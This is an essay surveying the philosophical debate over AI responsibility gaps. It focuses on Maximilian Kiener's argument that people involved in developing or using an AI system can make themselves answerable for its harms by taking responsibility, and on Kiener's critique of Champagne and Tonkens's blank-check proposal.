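# Kiener on whether AI responsibility gaps can be bridged by taking responsibility

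## What is the responsibility gap, and how have philosophers replied to it?

A responsibility gap, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, is a situation in which an AI system causes harm for which someone should be morally responsible, but nobody meets the conditions for moral responsibility. The standard examples are a driverless car that runs over a pedestrian, a surgical robot that paralyses a patient and an autonomous weapon that kills a civilian. People built these machines and other people chose to use them, but perhaps none of them could have foreseen or stopped the harm. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether such gaps exist and what to do about them. Maximilian Kiener's "Can we Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?" (2022) considers an unusual remedy, that someone involved could become responsible simply by declaring it, much as people bind themselves by promising.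 Whether that could work depends a good deal on what is missing in a responsibility gap, which philosophers disagree about.

### Why learning machines might leave nobody responsible

Andreas Matthias named the problem in "The responsibility gap" (2004). His argument starts from two conditions that most theories of moral responsibility include in some form. They are that a responsible person had enough control over the outcome (the control condition) and could have foreseen it (the epistemic condition). A driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail has an excuse because he lacked control, and a nurse who injects the wrong drug from a bottle mislabelled at the factory has one because she could not have foreseen the outcome.

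Older machines rarely cause trouble here. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, give the examples of the mechanical loom and the twentieth-century factory robot, which run without constant supervision but behave predictably in the conditions their makers planned for. If such a machine injures a worker in those conditions, and there was no freak breakdown, the responsible people are the ones who culpably failed to predict the injury or to prevent it. Matthias was worried about machines that also learn, so that the rules governing their behaviour can go on changing after they leave the factory. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

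1. A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. What a learning machine does depends partly on what it picks up in operation, so its makers and users can neither control nor foresee some of its behaviour.
3. So no maker or user is responsible for the harm that this behaviour causes.
4. The machine is not responsible either, because it is an unconscious artefact without any of the capacities of a moral agent.
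5. So nobody is responsible.

There is a responsibility gap here because both ways of reacting to the harm look unjust. Step 5 alone isn't enough for a gap, since it is also true of most earthquakes. Blaming the maker or the user in the traditional way would be unfair, since nobody has "enough control over the machine's actions", in the words of Matthias's definition (quoted in Oimann and Tollon, *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, 2025). But according to Vallor and Vierkant, blaming no one also seems to offend people's sense of justice, and it could erode their trust in the technology and in those who govern it.

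The second step is probably the most contestable, but even a careful company often can't eliminate unpredictability. The makers of a large neural network may know fairly precisely how often it makes mistakes but not when it will make the next one, because its inner workings are opaque, its outputs are partly random, and it interacts with surroundings that nobody can fully describe in advance. Vallor and Vierkant describe this unpredictability as a tradeoff for better overall performance.

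The obvious reply, and Johannes Himmelreich and Deborah Johnson have both argued along these lines, is that somebody chose to use an unpredictable machine and could have chosen not to. They seem clearly right about reckless deployments, but the case is harder when the deployment was a good idea. Suppose driverless cars kill far fewer people than human drivers do. Then a conscientious person would plausibly put them on the road, even knowing that one of them will eventually kill somebody. It is odd to blame her for that death when she made the right decision with all due care.

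Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call Matthias a "fatalist" because he argues that society must either give up learning machines or accept that nobody is responsible for what they do.

Robert Sparrow used the same reasoning to argue against autonomous weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). Suppose such a weapon kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the system would sometimes pick the wrong target, and they did not pick this one. The commander sent the weapon into battle, but the more freely it selects its targets, the less her orders determine its choices. Punishing the machine makes no sense, since it cannot suffer. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (2015), sum this up by saying that the robots are independent enough for people to deny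 responsibility for them, but too unlike people for blame or praise to make sense. Sparrow adds a premise from the ethics of war, that nobody fights justly unless someone can bear responsibility for the deaths, and concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

Sparrow's premise is widely held. Tigard (2021) observes in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* that many people think locating responsibility is a condition of both permissible medical practice and just war. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller rejected the premise in "Just War and Robots' Killings" (2016). They point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts that nobody is to blame. They would treat robots the same way, provided that the makers keep the failure rate as low as technology allows and that the robots reduce both the risk to each person and the total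 risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci find this close to begging the question. Engineers and courts know roughly what reasonable care for a bridge looks like, but what counts as reasonable care for AI is the very thing in dispute. Requiring only what is technically feasible also risks letting engineers settle a question that belongs to the public. This is a good objection to letting experts set the standard, but it doesn't save Sparrow's premise, because nobody would be to blame for some deaths even under a standard that the public had chosen.

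### The lorry driver

"Responsible" has had several meanings so far, and an example from Bernard Williams's *Moral Luck* (1981) helps to distinguish them. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We can suppose that he was sober, kept to the speed limit and had checked his brakes, and that the child ran out from behind a parked van.

The lorry driver caused the child's death, but he was not at fault. A person is at fault only if her harmful or wrongful conduct is neither justified nor excused, and he has an excuse. He therefore does not deserve blame. (A person can also be at fault without causing harm, as when a drunk driver gets home without hitting anyone.) Still, the lorry driver's position differs from that of a passer-by who saw the accident. Williams noticed that the driver will feel something no spectator feels, which he called agent-regret, and that people would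 have doubts about a driver who got over it too easily.

Suppose the child's parents ask the driver what happened. The passer-by might give them a better account, but the parents want to hear from the driver, and many people would think he owes them an answer. If he does, a person can owe an answer for a harm without deserving blame for it. This goes a step beyond Williams, who wrote about the driver's feelings and largely left such duties aside.

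Matthias's argument makes a stronger case that nobody deserves blame for what a learning machine does than that nobody has to answer for it. Control and foresight are plausible conditions for deserving blame, but it is much less obvious that they are conditions for owing an answer. The lorry driver could neither foresee nor prevent the accident, yet he seems to owe an answer for it. However, AI is a harder case than the lorry, because the company that sold a driverless car, or the passenger asleep in it, was not driving.

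### Tigard's denial

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) opposes both the pessimists, some of whom want a moratorium on AI systems, and the optimists who accept that a gap threatens but hope to close it. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, sets out the core of Tigard's case as a dilemma. If the harm can be traced to some human being, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If it can't, and the machine is no fitting target for blame either, then the demand for a responsible party has no proper object and people should give it up, so again there is no gap.

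Tigard also gives his own account of responsibility as a flexible social practice with several sides. He takes three notions from the philosopher David Shoemaker. Attributability concerns whether an act expresses the agent's character. Answerability concerns whether the agent can give the reasons for which she acted, though Kiener uses the word for an obligation to explain oneself. Accountability concerns whether resentment and sanctions are fitting responses to how the agent treated others.

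Machines seem to do badly on answerability, since an opaque system cannot give its reasons. Tigard replies that competent adults often can't either, for instance when implicit biases drive their decisions, yet people still ask them for reasons. For accountability, he concedes that there may be a mismatch between what a machine does and the responses that fit it, but he thinks people can repair it. They can take measures afterwards against designers, programmers or users, or they can require the machine itself to do better in future. People already cope with dogs that bite, even though dogs are neither predictable nor morally responsible.

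The first part of Tigard's dilemma is sound, but one reply to the second is that it may describe a responsibility gap without calling it one. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories can attribute to anyone and how much robust intuitions suggest someone should bear. On that definition, there is a gap when people want someone to answer for a harm but no one is responsible according to those theories. Tigard would need to show that the intuition is mistaken, not just that it has no proper object, since that is why it was troubling in the first place.

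Tigard's comparison with dogs supports him less than it seems to. A dog's owner knows that dogs bite, and she has a lead and a fence, so if her dog bites a visitor, there is usually something she should have done to prevent it. That is ordinary fault, which Matthias never denied still exists. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025), a paper on developers' responsibility for neural networks, makes a related objection to the two repairs. Measures against designers are possible, but it is unclear how to make them match the harm the network actually causes. Debugging a network that has gone wrong is sensible, but it does nothing about the risk that developers will release unsafe products.

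Vallor and Vierkant agree with Tigard that lack of knowledge and control is not unique to machines, but they question what he infers from this. Psychologists have found that people often do not know why they acted and make up reasons when asked. Some philosophers conclude that it may be unjustified to hold people responsible as we do, so the fact that we continue to do so isn't enough to defend the practice. Vallor and Vierkant favour a justification from Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, that being answerable to one another gradually makes people into more responsible agents. But this works because people are vulnerable to each other's reactions, which software isn't, and the employees of a large organisation are often too far removed from the victims for anyone's reproach to affect them.

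Oimann and Tollon trace some of this disagreement to a dispute that Peter Strawson opened in 1962. On one view, facts about a person's capacities, such as her control and knowledge, settle whether she is responsible, and practices of praise and blame can only reflect those facts accurately or inaccurately. On Strawson's view, the practices come first, and to be responsible is to be a fitting target of them. Among the writers on AI whom Oimann and Tollon examined, everyone who believes in the gap holds the capacity view. So Tigard's examples of biased adults and biting dogs will probably convince people who already think that practice comes first. Others can reply that these practices exist but are sometimes unjust.

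### Four gaps and a design remedy

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the debate mistakenly treats at least four problems, each with its own causes, as one.

The culpability gap is the one Matthias described, in which nobody deserves blame. Learning and opacity help cause it, but so does the number of people involved. A driverless car may depend on its driver, a manufacturer, several software companies, data from thousands of other drivers, and the agencies that set standards and license drivers, and each may have a legitimate excuse. Bureaucracies and corporations produced such gaps long before machine learning did, and political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the gap matters because people who can count on an excuse have less reason to be careful, and because victims may go without compensation and look for a scapegoat.

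The moral accountability gap concerns the everyday duty to explain one's reasons and actions to others. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system may be unable to tell her patient why she reached the diagnosis, partly because deep learning is opaque and partly because companies keep the workings of their products secret. This can happen even if no one has done anything wrong. Of the four gaps, this one is closest to what the lorry driver's case shows.

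Officials also have a duty to explain their decisions to the public. A public accountability gap arises when they cannot do so, and its cause is mostly organisational. Caseworkers once decided who received a benefit and could give their reasons. Automated systems shift much of that discretion to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms, whose work citizens never see. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes contractors who could not or would not explain the errors in welfare systems they had built for American states.

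The active responsibility gap is forward-looking. It arises when people who design or use AI don't recognise their obligation to prevent harm, or recognise it but lack the ability or motivation to act on it. One example is a manager who sincerely believes that her job is to give customers convenience and that their privacy is someone else's concern. Another is a soldier who knows the laws of war but has had too little training with a new weapon to follow them under pressure from his superiors.

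The authors are suspicious of single fixes because the causes differ. More explainable AI would not help if the explanation comes months later and reaches only specialists. New liability rules can settle who pays, but leave open who should explain the harm and who should have prevented it. The authors recommend designing for "meaningful human control", following a theory that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018. The theory applies to the whole arrangement of machines, people and institutions, and sets two conditions. Tracking requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can and cannot do. That person must also understand, and be able to live up to, her role as someone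 others may legitimately hold to account.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate tracking with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car was driving itself, but prosecutors charged the operator on board because she could have intervened. If one asks instead whose reasons shaped the car's behaviour, the answer includes Uber, which wanted to test features on public roads before they were safe, and the state's authorities, who had allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that both bear some culpability, at least at first sight, and owe the victim's family and the public an explanation.

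This is a more convincing account of Tempe than one that stops at the operator. Its main limitation is that it depends on designers having provided for a suitable person beforehand, so it offers little to the victim of a system whose designers did not. A suitable person also need not be guilty. Someone who understood a system's risks and was right to use it anyway meets the tracing condition, but is in much the same position as the lorry driver when harm follows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable.

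Others go further and doubt that gaps are bad. Peter Königs, in "Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps" (2022), argues that the pessimists need to explain more clearly when gaps arise and why anyone should mind, and he finds neither the feared consequences nor the appeal to just war persuasive. Danaher would even welcome some gaps. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs or fails someone, and the person who has to choose carries a heavy psychological burden. Handing such a choice to a machine can spare people that burden, but only if they don't then look for a human to bear it. This appeals to those who have to choose, but it offers less to the person who was harmed, who may want somebody to answer for the harm even without wanting anyone punished.

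### Responsibility by declaration

These replies look for a responsible person, arrange in advance for there to be one, or try to do without one. Kiener asks whether someone could create the responsibility afterwards by an act of will. Philosophers call this kind of ability a normative power. Someone with a normative power can change what people owe or are allowed to do by communicating the intention to change it.

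Promising is the clearest case of a normative power. If Ana promises to help Ben move house on Saturday, she owes him help that she may not have owed him before, and he can release her from the promise. Consent is another normative power. A surgeon who cuts into a patient without asking commits a serious wrong, but the patient's consent makes the same incision permissible. In both cases, the change comes about through the communicated intention to bring it about. Breaking a neighbour's window also creates an obligation, but the person who breaks it owes the repair whether or not she meant to take on that obligation. Normative powers have limits. Only the patient, or someone entitled to act for her, can consent to her operation, and a promise made at gunpoint does not bind.

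Kiener starts by assuming, without trying to prove it, that nobody is morally responsible for the harm that certain very advanced AI systems cause, a claim he later denied. He then asks whether taking responsibility could be a normative power, so that a person involved with such a system could become responsible for the harm by declaring herself responsible.

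## How does Kiener argue that people can make themselves answerable?

Kiener thinks that taking responsibility can be a normative power, but only for answerability. People cannot make themselves blameworthy by declaration, because blame requires fault and a declaration does not create it. Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, defines answerability as a moral obligation to explain oneself, normally for one's own harmful conduct, to those who have the standing to ask. It may bring further obligations, such as apologising, checking how the harmed person is doing, and taking precautions against a repetition.

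One of Kiener's examples is a surgical robot that paralyses a patient. To fill in some details, suppose that Ruth's surgeon, Hale, chose an autonomous robot with a better record than human surgeons to operate on her spine, and watched it throughout. Mei, an engineer, led the team that trained its software and tested it as thoroughly as anyone could ask. The robot makes an unpredictable cut, too fast for anyone to stop, and Ruth wakes up unable to move her legs. Kiener assumes that nobody is responsible in such a case. If so, Hale and Mei may feel terrible, and either might choose to tell Ruth what happened, but neither owes her that, and she has no complaint against them if both stay silent.

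Suppose Hale tells Ruth that he takes responsibility for what happened to her. If Kiener is right, Hale then owes her an account of why he chose the robot and what he saw it do, and probably an apology and some follow-up. Ruth can insist on all of this, ask for the explanation but waive the apology, or release Hale altogether. In informal settings, a person may also take responsibility simply by apologising, without using a set form of words.

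### Shoemaker's stricter notion

David Shoemaker, from whom Tigard took his three notions of responsibility, means something narrower by answerability. In *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015), he holds that to assess whether someone is answerable is to evaluate her judgment. As Kiener explains in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), a harmful outcome reflects a person's judgment if she still endorses her reason for acting despite the harm, or if it makes sense for her to look back at how she decided and change something. The lorry driver endorses no reason for hitting a child, and he drove so carefully that he has nothing to change. Shoemaker therefore says that he is not answerable for the accident. Hale seems to be in the same position regarding Ruth's injury, although he may well be answerable, in Shoemaker's sense, for choosing the robot.

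Kiener drops the requirement about judgment. His notion is closest to that of the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who also describes answerability as owing certain people an explanation. If answerability depended on how well Hale judged before the operation, nothing he said afterwards could make him answerable, because it would not change how he had judged. But people often create obligations by speaking. The obligations on Kiener's list are plausibly what Ruth would want from Hale, whatever one calls them, even if Kiener may seem to have made his task easier by redefining a word.

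### The argument from promising

Kiener's main argument for the power draws on David Owens's account of promising in *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012). Taylor (2013), in a review of the book, uses an example of T. M. Scanlon's to show a problem with the natural view that promises bind because people rely on them. A profligate friend promises to repay a loan, but the lender never believes that he will. Suppose that the lender doesn't care about the money either. Nobody has relied on the promise and nobody will be worse off if the friend breaks it, yet he still seems bound to pay.

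Owens explains this by saying that people have interests in what others are obliged or permitted to do, as well as in what they actually do. One of these "normative interests" is the authority interest, an interest in controlling what others owe. By accepting the promise, the lender gained authority over whether his friend has to pay. The friend wrongs him by not paying, unless the lender lets him off. In a passage quoted in Bennett (2015), *A Review of David Owens, Shaping the Normative Landscape*, Owens explains that the value lies in being able to create the obligation, not in fulfilling it. This power is good for the person who receives a promise, since it can even out an unequal relationship and helps people coordinate. It is also good for the person who makes one, because anyone who wants close relationships has an interest in being able to give others this kind of control.

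Kiener claims that people who suffer harm have a parallel interest, which he calls the answerability interest. Ruth has an interest in being owed an answer, and not just in getting one, because the obligation marks her injury as something that calls for acknowledgment from other people. Without it, her paralysis is like a natural misfortune, or like damage to an object that an insurer can settle. She also has an interest in controlling the obligation. If she can't, then the robot injures her, the hospital decides what to tell her, and she has no active part in what follows. The argument can be set out like this:

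1. People have an interest in authority over what others owe them, and others have an interest in being able to give them that authority.
2. The power to promise exists because it serves these interests, which would otherwise go unserved.
3. People who suffer harm have an interest in being owed an answer and in controlling that obligation, and those involved in the harm have an interest in being able to satisfy them.
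4. In a responsibility gap nobody owes the harmed person an answer, so only a power to take responsibility can serve these interests.
5. So the power to take responsibility has the same support as the power to promise, and anyone who accepts Owens's account of promising should accept it too.

This argument applies to past harm as well as future harm. Ruth's interest in having someone answer to her is at least as strong after the operation as before it, so Hale can take responsibility retrospectively. Hale's interests also carry weight in the argument, which is one reason Kiener does not extend it to blame and punishment.

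Step 3 is fairly plausible. An explanation Ruth is entitled to is worth more to her than one the hospital gives as a favour and can stop giving whenever its lawyers advise it to.

Step 4 is more doubtful, because Hale could promise Ruth an explanation and regular visits. He would then owe her these things, and she could hold him to them or release him. This would satisfy much of the answerability interest using only a power that everybody already accepts. The best reply is probably that Hale would then owe Ruth an explanation because he had promised one, whereas she wants him to owe it because of what happened in the operating theatre. This reply saves step 4, but it makes the answerability interest more specific than an interest in having and controlling an obligation.

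Even if it would be good for people to have this power, it doesn't follow that they have it. Taylor explains that Owens thinks the power to promise must be socially recognised to be real, and Bennett likewise finds that Owens's account depends on social convention as well as interests. Everyone knows what a promise is and what follows from it. It is less clear that there is a settled practice in which an engineer who says "I take responsibility" acquires new obligations, since people often use those words to admit responsibility they already bear. If there is no such practice, the parallel with Owens gives people a good reason to start one, but it doesn't show that Hale or Mei has the power today.

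### The contractualist argument

Kiener has a second argument for readers who don't accept Owens's method. Contractualists hold that the correct moral principles are the ones people would agree to under suitable conditions. In Scanlon's version, a principle is correct if nobody could reasonably reject it as a basis for informed and unforced agreement. Such principles usually require or forbid something, but Gary Watson pointed out that they can also give people powers. People need assurance and coordination, and they want to be able to commit themselves to one another, so nobody could reasonably reject a principle that lets them bind themselves by promising. Kiener thinks the same is true of a principle that lets the people involved in a harm make themselves answerable for it.

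A contractualist would ask what objections each affected person could raise to the principle. Hale has little to object to, since he takes on the burden only if he chooses to and doesn't expose himself to blame by doing so. Ruth gains a claim that she is free to waive. She could reasonably object if any stranger could claim responsibility for her paralysis, which would be arbitrary and perhaps insulting, but the principle excludes strangers. She might also worry that the hospital will pressure a junior technician to take responsibility so that nobody questions the managers. The principle doesn't exclude him, because he was involved. But his declaration wouldn't release anyone else from what they owe, and organisations can misuse promises in much the same way. So this seems to be a reason to watch how hospitals use the power rather than to deny that it exists.

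This argument avoids the problem about social practice, because contractualists hold that a principle is correct if nobody could reasonably reject it, whether or not people already follow it. But like the other argument, it depends on the answerability interest. If Ruth has reason to want only the explanation itself, there is little case for a power that makes Hale owe it to her.

### Who has the power

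Kiener argues that only people who were involved in developing or using the AI system can take responsibility for the harm it causes. If the power to take responsibility exists to satisfy answerability interests, he reasons, it belongs to those who can satisfy them at least in some basic way. Involved people are often well placed to explain what happened. More importantly, their involvement makes their response meaningful to the victim. An independent investigator might understand the robot's error better than Hale does, but Ruth would be baffled if the investigator took responsibility for it. The person's involvement must not already make them responsible, because then they would have no responsibility left to take.

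Hale and Mei can both take responsibility. Kiener compares people like them by proximity, which is how close their conduct was to the outcome in time or space, and relevance, which is how important their contribution was. Hale was in the room, while Mei finished her work months earlier in another city. But if Hale only used the robot for its intended purpose, Mei's contribution may have been more important. The higher someone scores on these measures, the more likely she is to satisfy Ruth's interest and the more valuable it is for her to take responsibility. The measures don't determine who has the power to take responsibility, so Mei can do so even if it would be better coming from Hale.

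David Enoch proposed such a power before Kiener did, in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011), partly to explain the case of the lorry driver. Enoch holds that a person is responsible for what lies in the core of her agency, such as her own actions, whether or not she admits it. Other things are too far away for her to take responsibility for them. Enoch cannot, for example, become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's owning slaves by saying that he takes responsibility for it. What Enoch calls the penumbra of a person's agency lies between the two, and may include the actions of her country, the actions of her young children and the uncontrolled consequences of what she does. She is not responsible for these things, but she can become responsible by taking responsibility for them, and sometimes she has a duty to.

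Kiener sees his condition as an improvement because "involvement in the development and use of AI" is more definite than "penumbra". This is only partly true, because it is unclear whether the salesman who sold the robot to the hospital was involved in its use, or whether the official who licensed it was involved in its development. The more significant difference is that Kiener can explain why the limit is where it is. He thinks involvement matters because of what it enables a person to do for the victim. His limit is also narrower in some cases. If a national health service bought the robot, an ordinary citizen might be able to take some responsibility for Ruth's injury on Enoch's view, as something her country did. She could not on Kiener's view, because she neither developed nor used the robot.

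### Reasons to take responsibility

Hale gives up something by taking responsibility, so he needs a reason to do it. Kiener appeals first to virtue. If Hale accepts a burden to help Ruth, he is generous and shows that he cares more about her than about saving face. Susan Wolf described a virtue of this kind in "The Moral of Moral Luck" (2001) but could not find a name for it. In a passage quoted in Sliwa's *Taking Responsibility* (2024), Wolf says that this virtue would lead someone to offer to pay for a vase she broke even if it was uncertain whether she was at fault. Kiener also argues that taking responsibility can create or preserve a valuable relationship between Hale and Ruth, and that it expresses the truth that human agents affect one another by accident as well as on purpose.

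Kiener thinks that taking responsibility is sometimes a duty, as when the harm is severe and nobody else could take responsibility in a meaningful way. Walking away would then humiliate the victim, and he cites Adam Smith's remark that people regard offering no apology or atonement as "the highest brutality". Ruth's injury is severe, but Hale and Mei could each take responsibility in a meaningful way, so each can point to the other. Most AI systems have many developers and users, so the clearest case for a duty, where only one person can meaningfully take responsibility, will be fairly rare. Kiener doesn't say that the duty exists only in such cases, but he doesn't explain how to assign it when several people qualify.

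### Do the victim's needs already create the obligations?

Ruth badly needs to know what happened to her. That need alone may oblige Hale to tell her, in which case his declaration is redundant.

Kiener replies that this can't be true of her answerability interest, because an interest in being owed something doesn't make anyone owe it. However much his neighbour would like him to be obliged to paint the neighbour's house, he isn't. The interest is too weak to create an obligation, which would burden Hale whether or not he agreed to it, but it can support a power to create one, because the power burdens him only if he uses it.

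The objection is stronger if it starts from Ruth's interest in receiving an explanation. Peter Singer argued that people ought to help others when they can do a great deal of good without sacrificing much, and telling Ruth what happened might meet that description. Kiener grants for the sake of argument that needs can create obligations in this way, but he doubts that they are the right kind of obligations. A duty to help people in need is normally like a duty to give to charity, in that no particular person has a right to the help. Ruth could not demand the explanation as her due, and she could not waive the duty to give it.

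This reply works better for Mei than for Hale. Surgeons ordinarily owe an honest account of an operation to the particular patient, who can decline to hear it. So Ruth probably already has a claim on Hale because he is her doctor. Mei has never met Ruth and has no such role, so a declaration from Mei would change much more than one from Hale.

Kiener also points out that needs cannot create an obligation to apologise. To apologise for something is to admit responsibility for it, and without responsibility the apology is only an expression of regret. An apology isn't fitting just because it would comfort Ruth, in the same way that a person isn't guilty just because punishing her would have good effects. This is a good point against the objection, but it creates some difficulty for Kiener too. An apology for Ruth's paralysis concerns Hale's part in the operation, which nothing he says a week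 later can change. Kiener has to assume that answerability acquired afterwards is the kind of responsibility that an apology admits, and this isn't obvious.

His last reply is that a power can be useful even where it isn't strictly needed. Ana promised to help Ben move house. If Ben is desperate for help and helped Ana when she moved, she may have owed him her help before she promised it. Her promise still settles when she will come, may make her obligation more stringent, and makes it explicit. Most people who could use help moving have no such claim on her, and she would owe them help only if she promised it. In the same way, Hale's declaration can turn a vague duty to be helpful into a definite one. It also gives Ruth a particular person to turn to, which matters when dozens of people worked on the robot and each could reasonably expect another to explain it. This benefit is modest, but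 it doesn't depend on the replies about rights and apologies.

### Does a duty to take responsibility already fill the gap?

If Hale has a duty to take responsibility, he owes something because of Ruth's injury even before he takes responsibility for it. That seems hard to reconcile with the assumption that nobody is responsible.

Sliwa presses a version of this objection against Enoch. If the lorry driver shrugs off the accident and goes home, then on Enoch's view he did not owe the family an apology, but he failed in a duty to take on the obligation to apologise. Sliwa replies that people condemn such a driver for not apologising, not for failing to create a duty to apologise. She also describes someone who promises to collect a friend from the station but arrives late because of a freak thunderstorm. She argues that it would be bizarre if the friend were not entitled to an explanation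 but could complain that the latecomer had failed to make himself owe one.

Sliwa herself argues that the lorry driver owes the apology from the start. People have a duty not to injure one another, not just a duty to be careful, so the driver has wronged the child even though he has an excuse. A wrong changes what people owe each other, and Sliwa calls the sum of these changes the wrong's normative footprint. An excuse makes the footprint smaller but does not erase it. Taking responsibility means accepting the footprint and committing to act on it, so nobody can take responsibility for a wrong that did not happen.

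This describes the lorry driver more naturally than Enoch's account does, but it is harder to apply to Ruth. The driver ran over the child himself, whereas Hale watched a machine injure Ruth and Mei was not there, so it is a stretch to say that either of them injured her. Sliwa allows people to take responsibility for wrongs that others commit, as when the head of a college answers for a Fellow's misconduct, but the robot is not a wrongdoer. If nobody wronged Ruth, there is no footprint for Hale or Mei to accept. A power to create an obligation might then be useful because there is no existing obligation to acknowledge.

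Kiener can also defend a duty to take responsibility. Someone can have a duty to use a normative power before its usual effects exist. For example, someone who has agreed to sign a lease has to sign it, but she owes no rent until she does. It also makes sense that bad luck could give Hale such a duty. Enoch observes that nearly all duties depend on circumstances that people don't control, and Sliwa herself says that someone who happens to be near a stranger having a heart attack may have to give him CPR.

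However, the comparison with the lease only shows that the two duties are distinct. Paying rent is a separate burden from signing, whereas a duty to make oneself answerable to Ruth is close to a duty to answer to her. If Hale has that duty and keeps quiet, she can reasonably ask him why, and he would owe her a reply. So where taking responsibility is a duty, part of the gap is filled before anyone speaks, and the declaration mainly settles what Hale owes and gives Ruth control over it. Taking responsibility fills the whole gap only where it is optional. That is a little awkward for Kiener, because the cases that make responsibility gaps seem troubling involve death and paralysis, and in those cases he is most inclined to say that someone has a duty to step forward.

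## How does his proposal differ from other proposals to take responsibility?

In 2015, Champagne and Tonkens proposed filling responsibility gaps by having military commanders volunteer in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever their autonomous weapons do. Kiener developed his view partly by criticising theirs. They replied in 2023 that someone who takes responsibility only after the harm, as he allows, is a kind of martyr.

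### The blank check

Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a war. They think he overlooked one candidate, a person of high military or political standing who accepts responsibility for the robots' actions ahead of time. She needs no other connection to what the robots do. They call this blank check responsibility because she accepts it without knowing how much she will have to answer for. If a drone later bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, she is open to blame and punishment for it. She can't refuse this responsibility and keep her post, because accepting it is a condition of the social prestige the post brings.

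They support the proposal with two analogies to cases where people already take on responsibilities by agreeing to them. A patient who consents to an operation gives up his right to complain if one of its known risks materialises and the surgeon did nothing wrong. And someone who accepts a university job acquires duties to teach.

The analogies show that agreement can change what people owe, which Kiener accepts, but not that it can make blame fitting. The patient can no longer complain about the complication, yet nobody thinks it is his fault. The lecturer deserves blame if she can't be bothered to turn up, but not if a flood keeps her at home, even though she accepted the job.

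### Kiener's two dilemmas

Kiener's first dilemma generalises this point. Suppose the commander tested the drones thoroughly, gave sound orders and had good reason to think that drones would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. Then she is not at fault when a drone bombs the surrendering soldiers, and blaming her is unfitting whatever she signed. If she was careless, she is at fault, and blame is fitting even if she signed nothing. The signature makes no difference in either case. Kiener compares signing to declaring yourself worthy of hatred, which gives nobody a reason to hate you.

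The dilemma depends on the claim that blame requires fault, and Kiener checks this against the main theories of blame. Some philosophers think blaming someone means judging her morally, and others think it means feeling something like resentment. Scanlon thinks it means changing one's relationship with a person because of what her conduct showed about her, for instance by no longer counting her as a friend. On any of these theories, blame is hard to tell apart from sadness or disappointment if the person is not at fault. Punishment without fault has the same problem, because a criminal conviction condemns the offender.

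The law could instead hold commanders strictly liable, which requires no proof of fault. A driver, for example, can be guilty of speeding even if a faulty speedometer misled her. Kiener gives three reasons not to treat commanders this way. First, strict liability is mostly for minor regulatory offences, whereas what the robots do might amount to war crimes. Second, it normally places the burden of a dangerous activity on those who gain most from it, and a commander who uses drones to protect her soldiers and serve her country probably isn't the one who gains most. Third, a conviction for killing innocent people carries a stigma that a speeding fine does not.

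These objections would be weaker if the commander had chosen the burden freely, which leads to the second dilemma. Under the 2015 proposal she chooses only once, when she accepts her post, and she can't foresee what she will become liable for. Kiener points out that people have just as much choice when they enter any other activity that carries strict liability, so the objections still apply. Champagne and Tonkens could instead let her decide repeatedly, while in post, whether to accept responsibility, but then she might always decline, and the responsibility gap would stay open.

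The first dilemma seems right to me as a matter of what blame is, but the second has a weakness.

It assumes that an army will use the weapons in battle even if the commander declines to accept liability for them, but an army does not have to do so.

### Vouching for each machine

Champagne and Tonkens (2023), in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, make use of this. They extend the blank check from weapons to all autonomous robots, and they make vouching a condition of activation. Nobody may switch a robot on until someone has publicly vouched for it, and nobody has to vouch. (They call the result "moral answerability", but they still have blame and punishment in mind, so in Kiener's terms it is liability.)

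This largely answers the second dilemma. A commander who has doubts about a drone can leave it switched off, so she has a real choice each time, yet no drone operates without someone who is liable for it. Her choice may be less free if her troops are under fire. The objections about serious crimes, stigma and foresight also remain. Champagne and Tonkens accept that a robot might cause a kind of harm that nobody had thought of, and they think that whoever takes responsibility for the robot accepts liability for that harm too.

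They answer the first dilemma by saying that "consensually-accepted indirect fault will do", especially when there is no other kind. They find fault with the person who vouches on two grounds. Without her, the robot would have stayed off and the harm would not have happened. She also knew that the robot could cause harm, even if she couldn't know that it would, so she can't treat the harm as an unforeseeable accident.

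Neither ground is enough. The lorry driver's accident would not have happened if he had stayed at home, but that doesn't put him at fault. Knowing about a risk isn't a fault either, unless the risk was unreasonable. Surgeons know that some of their patients will die, and they are right to operate when the alternative is worse. If the commander's risk was unreasonable, she was reckless, and she would have been just as reckless without vouching.

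Champagne and Tonkens anticipate a comparison with cases where the killer is a person. If a parent hires a neighbour who promised to be a good babysitter, and the neighbour kills the child, the parent may have trusted the wrong person, but no court would try the parent for murder. They think this is because the neighbour can suffer the punishment, whereas a robot can't. But suppose a mother honestly and carefully recommends a babysitter to another family, and the babysitter kills their child and then dies. Nobody is left to punish, and the mother did vouch for the babysitter, yet it would still be wrong to punish the mother. So vouching for someone doesn't make a person guilty of what they do, even when the culprit can't be punished.

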